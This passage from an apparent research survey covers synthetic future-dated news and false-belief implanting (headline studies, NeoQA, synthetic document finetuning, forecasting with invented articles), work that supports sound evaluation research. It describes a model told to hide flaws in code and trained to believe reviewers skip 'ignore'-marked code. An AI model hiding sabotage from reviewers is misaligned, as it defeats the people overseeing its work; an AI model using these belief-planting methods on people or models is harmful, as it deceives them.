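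The models especially overused one construction, a key phrase followed by a colon and an explanation. For example, LLaMA 3.1-8B wrote, in Italian, "The Moon is shrinking: earthquakes and landslides threaten future human missions", while ANSA's headline said in one plain sentence that the Moon was shrinking and how many metres it had lost. The construction appeared in about 90% of the headlines from LLaMA 3.1-8B and Minerva-7B and in 40% of those from ANITA-8B and the much larger LLaMA 3.1-70B.

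Removing the colon would probably not be enough to make machine headlines pass as human. Nissim and colleagues also trained a classifier to separate human headlines from machine ones, and it gives higher scores to headlines closer to human writing. LLaMA 3.1-70B scored 0.441 and ANITA-8B only 0.201, although both used the colon equally often. Language models may also not use colons this often in every setting. Of the 12 believable headlines that McCutcheon and Brogly print, only one has a colon, after the word "Breaking". This may be because those models had no article to compress, but they also wrote in English, and most were different models.

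The journalists preferred some of the generated headlines to the originals. For example, an ANSA headline about an earthquake clumsily used the Italian words for "quake" and "seismographs" together, which ANITA-8B's version avoided.

### Skew in topic

When the choice of subjects is left to a model, its headlines cover a different mix from a newspaper's. In the LLaMA 3 study, 23 of the 58 final categories were not on the researchers' list of 35. The additions include food security, disability rights, rural development, philanthropy and social justice, which are more typical of a development conference than of a newspaper. However, the researchers had pushed the model in this direction with follow-up prompts that asked for global issues and for areas it had not yet covered. They report that its headlines were already skewed towards some categories before they changed the prompt, but not how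 strongly.

The small models were not pushed in this way. Of the 12 believable headlines in the paper, six are about climate, energy or drought, four contain the word "global", and none is about sport, war or an election.

LLaMA 3 also produced the most duplicates when the category was vague. Removing them left 3 of 10 headlines in each of the categories "News" and "Government", but all 10 in each of "Gardening" and "DIY". A prompt that asks only for "a news headline" is also vague, so it may produce many duplicates.

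Using several models to write the headlines may not make them much more varied. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each from every model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the same. The average similarity between different models' answers was 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o shared whole phrases when describing an imaginary line of iPhone cases.

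These similarity scores overstate the problem because answers to the same request share a subject and a format, which raises the score. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that among pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, 20% to 32% still passed the 0.8 mark. Pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so shared subject and format don't explain all of the similarity, but nobody collected human answers for comparison.

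Their count of ideas is easier to apply to headlines. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and labelled what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. They then calculated the effective number of ideas,

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of idea i. It gives the number of equally common ideas that would be just as varied. The result was 6.2 for all the answers, but only 1.9 for those that committed to a single metaphor.

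An evaluator can also calculate the effective number of subjects. Suppose that 70 of 100 synthetic headlines are about climate and 10 each are about health, trade and space. The set has four subjects, but the effective number is 2.6. If a real front page has an effective number of 10, the synthetic set is far too narrow. A target model that sees 20 such headlines together may notice that they are synthetic, even if each one is convincing alone.

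### Skew in tone

The two headline studies are poor evidence of the tone that models choose by default. Babalola and colleagues asked for negative news, and the models produced it. McCutcheon and Brogly asked for fake headlines, and they acknowledge that this may have drawn the models towards popular tropes. Still, their believable examples suggest that exaggeration is a bigger problem than gloom. Roughly seven of the 12 report good news or a discovery and five report bad news, so neither dominates. But four contain the word "groundbreaking", "landmark" or "revolutionary", and hardly any report something ordinary, such as a committee postponing a decision.

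Giving a model the source article does not always keep the headline faithful to the article's tone. LLaMA 3.1-70B turned an article about strong growth in Italian biotechnology into a headline warning that Italy might be left behind. LLaMA 3.1-8B wrote a headline announcing the discovery of the "real cause" of the coronavirus's spread, a claim that was not in the article.

For an evaluator, a skewed tone can be worse than a detail that reveals the headlines are fake. If the news from 2028 is all crises and the target model becomes more cautious after reading it, the crises may have caused the change, rather than the date. The undated control text should be about equally alarming.

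### Skew in novelty

No study found here measures how often generated news continues an existing story rather than reporting a surprise. The printed examples mostly continue existing stories, and nearly all of the 12 believable headlines from the small models could have appeared in 2019. The crude headlines contain many events that have never happened, but some of these, such as alien invasions, are old ideas.

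The similarity scores for LLaMA 3 fit this. Its headlines also varied less in how closely they matched the live news, with a standard deviation of 0.069, against 0.087 for the short archive headlines. But all of its headlines were negative and brief, which would reduce the variation anyway.

A headline that could belong to any year is unlikely to make the target model suspicious, but it also gives the model no evidence that the year is 2028. A future-dated headline has to report something that was not true at the knowledge cutoff. Otherwise, the date line is the only evidence of the year.

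Asking a model for a list of events and choosing from it may turn up less obvious ones that repeated requests for a single event would miss. In the metaphor data, 132 of the 750 answers offered several metaphors instead of one, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in those answers. Most of the lists came from five of the 15 models, though, so those models may simply be more inventive.

### A plain prompt and a better one

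A plain prompt leaves all of these choices to the generator:

> Write a news headline dated 16 March 2028.

Going by the small models' examples, an evaluator should expect something like "Global Leaders Reach Landmark Climate Deal". A better prompt makes most of the choices in advance:

> Write one headline for the UK business section of the Financial Times, 16 March 2028. Subject: interest rates. First list ten different events that the story could report, then write a headline for the seventh. Use at most ten words. Name the institution and give one figure. Report a single fact in a plain sentence, without a colon.

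A good result would be "Bank of England holds rates at 3.25% in split vote". (Both headlines are invented for illustration.)

The evaluator lists the subject of every story on the newspaper's front pages from, say, ten recent days, and draws one at random for each synthetic headline. If 4 of 40 stories are about football, about a tenth of the synthetic headlines will be too. Using ten days keeps one big story from dominating the list. The generator should be given only the subject, because it might continue the real story if it were given the headline. Drawing subjects this way corrects the mix of topics but not the lack of novelty, since a front page from 2026 has no subjects that first appear in 2028. A script should also draw the number of the event at random, so that the generator's most likely idea is not used every time.

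There is a good, though indirect, reason to use the same outlets for the synthetic headlines and for the real ones that supply the false-alarm rate. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models pairs of news stories that had the same meaning but were attributed to different outlets, and asked which story had the higher journalistic standards. Several models, mostly the larger ones, consistently favoured certain outlets. The form of the name also mattered, as GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its X handle. Rating a story's standards is not the same as believing that its event happened, so these results don't show that a well-known name makes future news more credible.

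Only one line of the table below includes a measured gain from changing a prompt, and that gain was on metaphors.

| Change to the prompt | What researchers measured | What is only reasoned |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the subject from front pages | Schaeffer and colleagues made answers more varied by changing the prompt | Headlines will have a realistic mix of subjects |
| List events before choosing one | Lists of metaphors contained ideas that single answers lacked | The chosen events will be less predictable |
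| Fix the outlet | Khan and colleagues found that outlet names change models' choices | The target model will believe the event |
| Ask for a name and a figure | Babalola and colleagues found few names and no figures in LLaMA 3's headlines | Asking for them closes the gap without adding new tells |
| Ask for one fact and no colon | Nissim and colleagues found too many details and colons | The instruction works, and the target model notices the difference |
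| Limit the length | Models often ignored such limits | A limit in the prompt helps at all |
| State the date | Nothing | The generator will write for 2028 instead of its own present |

Increasing the generator's randomness is not a good substitute for these changes. When Jiang and colleagues used a sampling method designed to increase variety, 61% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

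Public projects have tried something similar, judging the results by eye. AI Writing Headlines (2023), a website of machine-written news that ran until July 2025, moved all its prompts to the year 2085 in January 2024. Its creator said the new prompts were more believable, covered more topics and avoided cultural clichés, but published no measurements. An evaluator writing headlines for 2028 also has to consider their accuracy, which the site could ignore because readers don't expect a newspaper set in 2085 to be accurate.

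The more names a prompt asks for, the more chances the generator has to introduce an anachronism. Naming the Bank of England is safer than naming its governor, because institutions usually outlast the people who run them. If a headline needs a person, the evaluator should choose the name and put it in the prompt.

Models often exceed length limits, so a script should count the words in each headline and discard those that are too long. The script can also compare the shares of proper nouns and numerals with those on the real front pages. This comparison would have revealed the gap in LLaMA 3's headlines within the first batch of 50.

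## NeoQA: articles written from an invented chain of events

When a generator writes each headline separately, the headlines may contradict each other. Three reports of the same interest rate decision, for example, may give three different rates and name three different governors, and a target model that reads all three can detect the contradictions. An evaluator can avoid this by deciding on the events before the generator writes any articles. *NeoQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) did this for 150 events in an invented world.

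NeoQA tests how well models answer questions from documents supplied with the question. Its news articles are not meant to pass as real. Tests of this kind become less useful over time if they use real news, because later models learn about the events in training and can answer from memory. Invented events avoid this problem as long as the dataset itself stays out of the training data. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the events, articles and questions.

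### Building a timeline

The dataset has 15 timelines, each a chain of ten events in one storyline. Each timeline starts from a seed, a one-sentence summary of its first event. GPT-4o listed 20 news genres and 20 types of event for each genre, then wrote ten summaries for each type without using names. The researchers drew 15 of these roughly 4,000 summaries at random. One described the opening of a pop-up restaurant selling fusion desserts.

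Each event then goes through the same steps:

1. GPT-4o expands the summary into an outline of ten sentences, each stating one fact.
2. It adds up to two sentences of detail after each fact, keeping to what a reporter could know at the time. The finished outline has 20 to 30 sentences.
3. It compares the outline with all earlier events and corrects any contradictions, changing as little as possible.
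4. It lists the new names, and a script looks each one up on Wikipedia. If Wikipedia has a match, GPT-4o proposes another name, and so on until there is none.
5. It writes a record for each new person, place or organisation, and updates the records of existing ones that took part in the event.
6. It proposes a varied set of next events, and a random draw picks one.
7. It rewrites that event in three versions, of which only one can happen. A second random draw picks the version that becomes the next summary.

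Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. NeoQA mostly sets it high for steps that need invention, and sets it to zero for steps that check or correct.

The story stays consistent largely because of the records. The record for Selvia Renek, a food blogger in the dessert timeline, gives her date of birth, nationality, degree, height and eye colour, along with a dated history of what she did in eight of the ten events. GPT-4o receives all the records and earlier outlines whenever it writes a new event, so its input already includes Renek's occupation and which side she took in April.

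The outline prompt also forbids words such as "groundbreaking", "worldwide" and "global", asks for small local developments and discourages stories about new technology. The headlines that McCutcheon and Brogly got from small models show the habits these instructions try to prevent, so GPT-4o probably had them too. The later prompt for writing articles has no such ban, and one article in the paper reports that the town of Silverhollow has introduced "groundbreaking" safety rules for public art. Evaluators should therefore repeat any word ban in the prompt for each step.

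### Why changing the names was not enough

Glockner and colleagues judged that invented names alone would not stop a model from relying on real-world knowledge. If GPT-4o retold a famous corporate scandal with every name changed, a model that had read about the real scandal could still guess the ending without looking at the articles. Without random draws, a generator tends to continue a story in the most likely way, which may be how similar real stories went. The draws move the story away from that continuation, and each later event has to build on the result.

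Nine draws among three versions give a timeline 3⁹ = 19,683 possible courses, but these vary less than the number suggests because GPT-4o is instructed to keep the topic, the main character, the date and the scale of the event the same in all three versions, and to keep good news good and bad news bad. Larger changes have to come from the earlier draw, whose prompt calls for good and bad developments centred on different people. In the dessert timeline, one continuation that was not drawn had the company suspend operations for an internal audit. Renek's record mentions an audit's findings in July, so the company underwent an audit of some kind anyway.

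The researchers report no comparison between timelines made with and without the draws, so it is unclear how much the draws help. One result suggests that the stories remained fairly predictable. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, answered a sample of 250 four-option questions without seeing the articles. It did no better than chance on questions about lengths of time, at 24.4%, but got 53.6% of the other questions right. The researchers found no obvious giveaways in the questions, and they suspect that GPT-4 Turbo benefited because a model had written the answers and models assign high probability to similar wording.

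If that is correct, a target model related to the generator may find the synthetic news unusually easy to predict. But GPT-4 Turbo also scored above chance on quizzes about real news from after its cutoff, probably by ruling out implausible options, so the synthetic text isn't necessarily the cause of the result.

### From facts to articles

For each event, GPT-4o wrote articles in the style of four invented newspapers: SensationalNews, ObjectiveNews, ProgressiveNews and ConservativeNews. Each has a long profile of its values, favourite topics and dislikes. Writing as each newspaper in turn, GPT-4o chose three subsets of the outline's facts and wrote an article from each. This gives 12 articles per event and 1,800 in total. They average 356 tokens, or roughly 270 words, and contain about six facts each.

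GPT-4o, no longer given the newspaper's profile, then revised each draft twice. In one revision it removed claims the facts did not support, unless the article presented them as speculation. In the other it added any chosen facts missing from the draft.

The articles on one event therefore differ much as real coverage does. Two newspapers covering the same council meeting leave out different details but agree on the result of the vote. An evaluator who wants a target model to find several reports of one event in its search results needs those reports to agree on the facts, and generating each article from a separate prompt can't guarantee that.

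The differences in editorial line are less convincing. The one article the paper attributes to ConservativeNews describes a boycott over unethical suppliers, and nothing in it is recognisably conservative. GPT-4o made the two revisions without the profile, which may have weakened the style even though its instructions were to preserve it.

### The dessert scandal

The restaurant timeline begins in mid-March 2024, when Amber Glaze Delights opens in Calder Square, in the city of Alveris, and draws over 500 visitors on its first day. Renek praises its signature dessert, a maple and citrus panna cotta called Amber Silk. The company announces that it will stay for three weeks, and its organisers are considering a mobile version that could visit other cities.

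In an event dated 10 April, Renek publishes an investigation into the company's suppliers. The ConservativeNews article, headlined "Amber Glaze Delights Faces Backlash Over Transparency Concerns Amid #SourcingScandal", reports that the hashtag appeared in over 2,000 posts within 24 hours. Residents have started a petition and a boycott, and influencers who had praised the desserts have withdrawn their endorsements. Renek is still a food blogger of the same nationality. In a July article, she questions whether a new certification scheme for ethical suppliers is strict enough, which is consistent with her April investigation.

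The dates fit less well. A restaurant that opened in mid-March for three weeks should have closed by about 5 April, yet on 10 April residents are petitioning it to suspend operations. It may have extended its stay or started the mobile version, but neither is in the article. The records help keep a person's job and nationality consistent, but finding this error requires working out when the three weeks ended. GPT-4o missed it, although its instructions were to look for dates set by earlier events.

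Glockner and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may introduce many inconsistencies into a timeline, but they did not measure how many. An evaluator could keep a separate list of dated commitments, such as closing days and deadlines, and have a script flag each one when the story passes its date. Having a person read the whole timeline would also help, and it takes less time than reading 120 articles.

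### What the quality checks cover

To create questions that models should refuse to answer, the researchers had to know exactly which facts each article contained. They checked this with an entailment model, which predicts whether a text implies a given sentence. They also had people check a sample of the answers.

| Check | Cases | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The article contains a fact chosen for it | 10,675 | 98.1% |
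| The article omits a fact not chosen for it | 370,205 | 92.2% |
| The same, for facts from the article's own event only | 27,413 | 95.0% |
| People agree with the dataset's answer | 350 | 94% |

The 92.2% is better than it looks, because in most of the remaining cases the entailment model gave no usable verdict, and it found an unwanted fact in only 0.5%. However, about 93% of these cases pair an article with facts from a different event, which the article was unlikely to contain. Facts from the same event are a harder test, and the model found an unwanted fact in 0.9% of those cases.

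These results show that GPT-4o can write articles that stick closely to a list of facts, but the articles may also contain other inventions. The entailment model checked only for facts from the outlines, so an article with all six of its chosen facts and a seventh that GPT-4o made up could still pass.

Three annotators judged each question in the human check, and their majority agreed with the dataset 94% of the time. They knew from the instructions that the news was fictional. They also saw a written argument for each proposed answer, and for the trick questions they read two relevant sentences instead of full articles. Their agreement is good evidence that the answers are correct, but it doesn't show whether a reader would believe the news.

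The researchers tested seven open models from 2024, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The models were fairly good at finding answers in the articles but poor at detecting questions that did not match them. The best overall, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, answered 79.4% of the questions that required linking two facts about the same person or thing. Of the questions in which the researchers had changed a detail to contradict the articles, it identified only 38.6% as unanswerable. When the articles lacked the fact that identified the person in the question, the models' mistakes were mostly answers given as though the fact were there.

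Models that overlook details this often might well miss the problem with the three weeks. But these models are small and two years old, so an evaluator should assume that a current target model overlooks less.

### How it would do as future news

Some of NeoQA's timelines contain dates in 2026 and 2027, so parts of the dataset were synthetic future news when it came out in 2025. The researchers did not test whether readers mistook any of it for real news. They argue that invented people and places make an objective comparison with real news impossible.

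That is too pessimistic for an evaluator's purposes. An evaluator could mix the articles with real local news from after the target model's cutoff, which also names many people who don't appear in the model's training data. The hit rate and false-alarm rate would then show whether the model can distinguish the invented articles from the real ones.

NeoQA's articles would probably do badly on such a test, because everything in them is unfamiliar to the model. Alveris is in a country called Varentia, and its residents post on a network called SnapGram. Local news often mentions unfamiliar bakeries or bloggers, but a model that has never heard of the country has good reason to treat the article as fiction. Gemini 3 treated a real newsletter as fiction partly because of a single unfamiliar name, GPT-5. This doesn't matter for the question-answering test, since a model can answer questions about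 Varentia without believing it exists.

The personal names are odd too. The dessert timeline includes Lanika Syrell, Coren Deidran and Dorian Vex, which sound like names from a fantasy novel. The Wikipedia check probably makes this worse. Many ordinary names, such as John Miller, would fail because they belong to someone with a Wikipedia page, so GPT-4o has to keep trying until it finds one that passes. For a private citizen in a news story, it would be better to use a common name and check only that the character couldn't be mistaken for a well-known person with that name.

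Real reports also remind readers of what happened earlier. NeoQA's articles mostly can't do this, because GPT-4o wrote each one without seeing the histories in the records. Two articles from 8 July discuss the certification scheme at length, but neither mentions the scandal at Amber Glaze Delights. Giving GPT-4o the histories would fix this, but the researchers had a reason to withhold them, since each article was supposed to contain only the facts chosen for it.

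All three articles that the paper prints in full end with a general reflection. In one, attendees leave a meeting hopeful about solutions that will benefit the whole community. A newspaper article would more likely end with the last fact. A target model given a dozen of these endings in a row may detect the pattern.

The small local stories avoid exaggeration, but apart from the dates themselves nothing in the printed articles ties them to 2024.

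The method is also a lot of work for a few headlines. Based on the number of prompts, one event and its 12 articles take at least 64 calls to the generator, not counting corrections. An evaluator who doesn't need questions can skip the 12 calls that only tag names in the finished articles. The other calls are worth making when the target model will see many articles about the same few years.

### Keeping real institutions

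An evaluator can keep the chain of events and the records but set the story in the real world. The story would use real countries, central banks, large companies and newspapers, but invented private individuals and small firms. This removes the most obvious sign that the articles are fictional, but it changes several parts of the method.

The records can no longer start empty, so before the first event the evaluator has to enter facts about each institution as of the target model's cutoff, such as the current interest rate and the date the governor's term ends. The generator shouldn't supply these facts from memory, because its knowledge may be out of date. The Wikipedia check also has to be reversed for institutions, to confirm that the name exists and that the details in the record are right.

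In the earlier example, the invented central bank's trend pointed to a rate of 3.25% in March 2028. Suppose the random draw produces one surprise before then.

| Date | Event | Rate in the record |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Starting point, entered by the evaluator | 4% |
| January 2027 | Cut of a quarter point | 3.75% |
| July 2027 | No cut, because food prices have jumped | 3.75% |
| January 2028 | Cut of a quarter point | 3.5% |
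| 16 March 2028 | No change | 3.5% |

The March story now reports 3.5%, and a report on mortgages from the same week can use the same figure. Either article can mention the previous summer's food prices, which explain the difference if the target model predicted 3.25%. The invented future also no longer looks as if everything happened as planned.

The target model can also check news about real institutions against other information. It has no way to check whether a blogger in Alveris wrote about suppliers, but its training data may show that the bank doesn't meet in March or that it announces decisions on Thursdays. A model with a search tool can look for the decision on the bank's own website and find nothing, so the evaluator would have to control the search results as well.

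Articles about real institutions also become unusable over time. A story about a real bank's decision in March 2028 cannot test a model that has read what the bank actually did. NeoQA should work as well for a model trained in 2030 as for one trained in 2025, as long as the dataset does not leak into training data, and Glockner and colleagues released it in encrypted form to reduce that risk. An evaluator writing about a real bank has more reason than they did to keep the files private, because a later model might learn a false interest rate for a real country if the story leaked into training data before March 2028.

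## Invented events placed after the cutoff and trained into a model

Some researchers train models on invented events through synthetic document finetuning (SDF). A generator writes thousands of documents that present an invented fact as true, and the researchers train the target model on them as if they were ordinary pretraining text. The documents include news articles, textbook passages, scripts and commentary. The aim is to give the model a false belief and see what it does, for example to tempt a misbehaving model into revealing itself. The technique is now fairly routine, and Apollo Research's *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* collects tips from the company's use of it.

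Training the target model on invented events avoids having to show it an article that it might call a forgery, as Gemini 3 did with Karpathy's. But the training also changes the model, so the evaluator is no longer testing the model people use.

### From an invented world to thousands of documents

Most later work adapts the method that Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, published at Anthropic. Applied to the invented central bank, it would go like this:

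1. Write a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the fact is true. It would cover the bank's rate cuts, the jump in food prices in 2027 and the decision on 16 March 2028 to hold the rate at 3.5%.
2. Summarise it as a set of key facts, such as the rate itself.
3. For each key fact, list types of document that might mention it, such as a newspaper report or a mortgage broker's newsletter.
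4. For each type, list ideas for particular documents. One newsletter might advise first-time buyers to fix their rate.
5. Write several documents from each idea.
6. Criticise and rewrite each document to make it more realistic and more consistent with the invented world.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses 11 key facts, 75 document types for each fact and 40 ideas for each type, which makes 33,000 ideas, with one to ten documents written from each. Wang and colleagues usually trained on 40,000 documents. Smaller sets can also work. In *Propensities Please* (2026), about a million tokens of training was enough for models to recall one or two key facts well, and the researchers used two million to be safe. All 1,800 NeoQA articles come to about a third of that.

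Wang and colleagues first reported that the revision step greatly increased belief, but they added a correction in June 2025. Because of a bug, the generator had written the first drafts without the universe context, so the drafts sometimes contradicted the invented world, and revision had been correcting those contradictions. With the bug fixed, revision helped only modestly.

Models rated the revised documents as more consistent but less realistic. Realism seems to matter little for teaching a model the events. On the strictest test of belief, a million tokens of paraphrased universe context worked about as well as a million tokens of revised documents. Wang and colleagues also trained on real articles about true events after the cutoff. Synthetic documents taught the events about as well as an equal amount of real text. These results aren't evidence that the same documents would look real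 in a prompt, where the target model can examine them.

A later version of the method is also useful for prompts. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) varies each document's style, length and stance towards the invented fact. Some documents state the fact outright, while others assume it or mention it in passing, as real coverage does. Most articles that mention an interest rate, for example, are about something else. A final edit removes placeholders, hedging and any allusion to the true version. One resulting document, a short essay called "Goodbye to the Great Red Spot", describes the disappearance of Jupiter's storm in December 2026. It gives the date of the spacecraft's observation and mentions that textbooks have switched to the past tense.

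### Three classes of fact

Wang and colleagues sorted their false facts by how strongly they contradicted what the model already knew. They paired each one with a true version to see which the model followed after training.

| Class | True version | Version in the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the cutoff | President Trump announced the $500 billion Stargate project | He announced a $5 billion project called Gateway |
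| Changed event from before the cutoff | Saudi Arabia was the only bidder for the 2034 World Cup | It was one of twelve bidders |
| Glaring falsehood | Gravity weakens with the square of distance | It weakens with the cube of distance |

All the events after the cutoff were altered versions of real events that had happened by the time of the experiment. The target model had not been trained on the real events, so they were future news relative to its training data.

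Wang and colleagues count a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in many contexts. They used four tests:

- A multiple-choice question about the invented version, which may not offer the true version as an option.
- A multiple-choice question that offers both versions.
- An open question, after which another model judges which version the answer fits.
- A comparison in which the model reads full descriptions of both worlds and reasons about which is more likely to be real.

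Training moved the answers towards the false version in all three classes on the first three tests. On the comparison, the strictest test, the trained models were most likely to choose the false version for invented events after the cutoff, less likely for changed events from before it, and least likely for glaring falsehoods. A version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve a physics problem, but recognised the true law when it saw both descriptions.

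A model trained on the false law has two accounts of gravity, one from about 40,000 invented documents and one from all the physics texts in its earlier training. Which account it uses depends on the question. When a model is trained on an invented event dated after its cutoff, it has only the invented account of that event, and nothing in its earlier training contradicts it.

The choice of events also made this class easier. Wang and colleagues picked newsworthy events, which tend to be surprising, so the false versions were often more plausible than the truth. Even models that hadn't been trained on the false versions sometimes picked them. If such a model picks the false version 70% of the time and training raises that to 95% (invented figures), training accounts for only 25 percentage points. The results are therefore weaker evidence about events the model would rate as unlikely, such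 as a bank doubling its rate overnight.

An event dated after the cutoff can still contradict what the model knows. One of Sutradhar and Roger's invented facts is that the physics laboratory CERN announced a "chrono force" in March 2026 that acts only on very fast particles. Nothing in the training data contradicts the announcement itself, but much of physics makes it unlikely.

On events from either side of the cutoff, the trained models declined to answer about 20% of the time on the grounds that the event was too recent for them to know about, compared with 50% for untrained models. Wang and colleagues left these refusals out of the scores. The refusals matter for future news because a model can evidently be trained on thousands of documents about an event and still treat it as beyond its knowledge. The four tests cover the event but not the current date, so a model could pass them all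 and still answer as if it were 2024. The verb-tense test that van Adrichem and colleagues used on prompts would be a good way to check whether training changes the date the model treats as the present.

### Belief depth

A model might repeat an invented fact without relying on it for anything else. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, therefore measured what they call belief depth, which consists of generality, robustness and internal representation. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 24 facts, one at a time. They added a class of subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself with methane from the air.

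Generality is whether the model uses the fact in tasks that don't mention it. To test this with the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the researchers asked models for smart-oven code, safety advice for a commercial bakery and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. The budget depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. Models trained on false facts used them in tasks like these, and so did untrained models given the facts in a system prompt.

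Slocum and colleagues tested whether trained and prompted models would keep to the inserted facts when challenged. They told the model that it had just learned something false, asked it to find errors in text that agreed with the fact, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often gave up their facts, while trained models mostly kept to theirs unless the facts were glaringly false. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, didn't consistently reduce belief in a trained Qwen3-32B. None of the six facts in that experiment was an event after the cutoff, however.

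To test internal representation, Slocum and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations and predict whether it treats a statement as true. An ordinary probe classified most implanted facts as true, whether they came from training or from a prompt. For a harder test, the researchers trained 20 false and 20 true facts into the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and built probes to separate true from false. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the one left out. These probes caught most of the false facts but missed every event after the cutoff and three of the five changed events from before it.

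The model had no information that could have exposed the invented events as false, which may explain why it appears to believe them so deeply. A person who reads a false report from a distant town likewise knows nothing that contradicts it. The result is encouraging for an evaluator who only needs the model not to object, but it provides little evidence of whether the model would keep believing the event after seeing evidence against it.

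The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the researchers suspect that the probes also used this difference to recognise implanted facts. Small models similarly write headlines with words like "groundbreaking" and "landmark".

None of these measures fully rules out pretence, since a model that is playing along may give the same answers as one that believes the invented events happened. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that telling whether SDF has worked is essentially the same problem as finding out what any model believes, and that apparent beliefs produced by training may still be role-play or depend on context.

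### The same fact in a prompt

Wang and colleagues found that putting the whole invented world in the system prompt matched or beat SDF on the simpler tests for plausible facts, but did much worse for glaring falsehoods. They also told a model to hide flaws in code and trained it to believe, falsely, that human reviewers skip any code marked with an "ignore" comment. The model sometimes used the comment, which would have made its sabotage easy to find. A sentence in the system prompt had the same effect as the training, and the researchers called SDF "overkill" for this purpose.

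Sutradhar and Roger tried to get the benefits of training without a new training run for each fact. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on documents about thousands of false facts, and put the relevant fact in a special tag before each document. At test time they put a new fact in the tag and used the model normally. A response counted towards the "belief rate" only if it was consistent with the fact and never mentioned the tag or the prompt, even in its reasoning.

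The reported belief rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The last two figures may include responses that mention the prompt, because an appendix gives lower rates without such mentions, rising from about 0.54 for 100 facts to about 0.76 for 4,000.

Events after the cutoff are the easiest to train in because the model knows nothing else about them, but they were a weak point for this method. On every test of whether the model used the fact elsewhere, the method did worse on these events than training on the single fact. Sutradhar and Roger explain that, with no other knowledge of the events, the model attributes them to the prompt.

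A model that credits the prompt for a fact may still believe it, however, just as a person who read the interest rate in this morning's newspaper might say so and still choose a mortgage based on it. In one comparison, the original Qwen3-8B followed the fact in 30% of responses, but only 8% of responses followed it without mentioning the prompt. An evaluator who wants to know whether news from 2028 changes behaviour should count all 30%, and look separately for signs of disbelief or role-play. Larger models may credit the prompt more often. After training, Qwen3.6-27B followed the facts in about 90% of responses, but at most 20% of responses followed them without mentioning their source.

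The researchers also tried rewarding the model for not mentioning the prompt. This raised the belief rate, but they acknowledge that it may only have taught the model not to mention the source. Evaluators should avoid this reward because they need those mentions to detect when the target model doubts the news.

### What training does to the target model

Training a model on invented documents can change more than the intended belief. Slocum and colleagues found that a trained model tended to bring up its implanted fact in reply to unrelated questions unless they marked the synthetic documents with a prefix and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a 3-billion-parameter model also changed beliefs that should have stayed the same. An 8-billion-parameter model kept those beliefs more reliably, but did not always update related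 beliefs to fit the new fact.

Training a model on invented events mostly leaves its general ability intact. Wang and colleagues found little change in Claude 3.5 Haiku or Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o-mini's general ability fell a lot, probably because OpenAI's service only allowed training on replies to a user, so they had to present each document as a reply.

A more awkward side effect for this kind of evaluation is a weaker sense of what is real. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether 24 real things and 24 fictional ones, such as Hogwarts or the invented Ondari River, were real, and calculated

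separation = mean P("real") for real things − mean P("real") for fictional things.

A model scores 1 if it distinguishes them perfectly and 0 if it can't. Training on a single false fact lowered the score, but the version trained on many tagged facts kept most of the original model's ability. A target model with a low score might accept other synthetic news too easily, so its hit rate would reveal little about the model people actually use.

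If the trained model behaves differently from the original, the invented news may not be the cause. For comparison, the evaluator needs a second copy trained on the same amount of generated text about equally dull events from before the cutoff. Training either copy requires access to the weights or a training service, which outside evaluators often lack for commercial models.

The choice between prompt and training also depends on which future the evaluator wants to imitate. A model released in 2026 and still in use in March 2028 will probably have the same weights, so it will get news of the bank's decision from a prompt or a search. Putting the news in the prompt reproduces that situation, including the chance that the model won't treat the news as real. Training on the news is closer to how a newer model would get it, from training data that runs to 2028. The prompt is the better choice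 for an evaluator who wants to know how today's model will behave after two years of use, and training is mainly useful for checking whether a failure to treat the articles as real explains the result.

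## Articles written to support one answer to a forecasting question

An evaluator who puts synthetic news in a prompt or search result needs to know whether the target model will act on it. Forecasting researchers measure this by asking a model how likely an event is, asking again after giving it an invented article that points to one answer, and comparing the two forecasts. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, did this with 500 questions to find out how easily false news could mislead automated forecasters. Every question dates from after the models' cutoffs, so the articles closely resemble synthetic future news.

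### The questions and the articles

The 500 questions come from ForecastBench, a public collection of forecasting questions, and all have known outcomes. The answer was yes for 15% of them. One question asked whether Tether, a cryptocurrency company, would become insolvent in 2025.

For real news, Lu and Zhang used 17.4 million articles from a web crawl. The forecaster could search only articles crawled in the 60 days before the forecast date. Lu and Zhang relied on the crawl date because the articles' own dates ran from 1995 to 2029. The crawl ended in September 2025, so some real articles evidently carry future dates, presumably by mistake.

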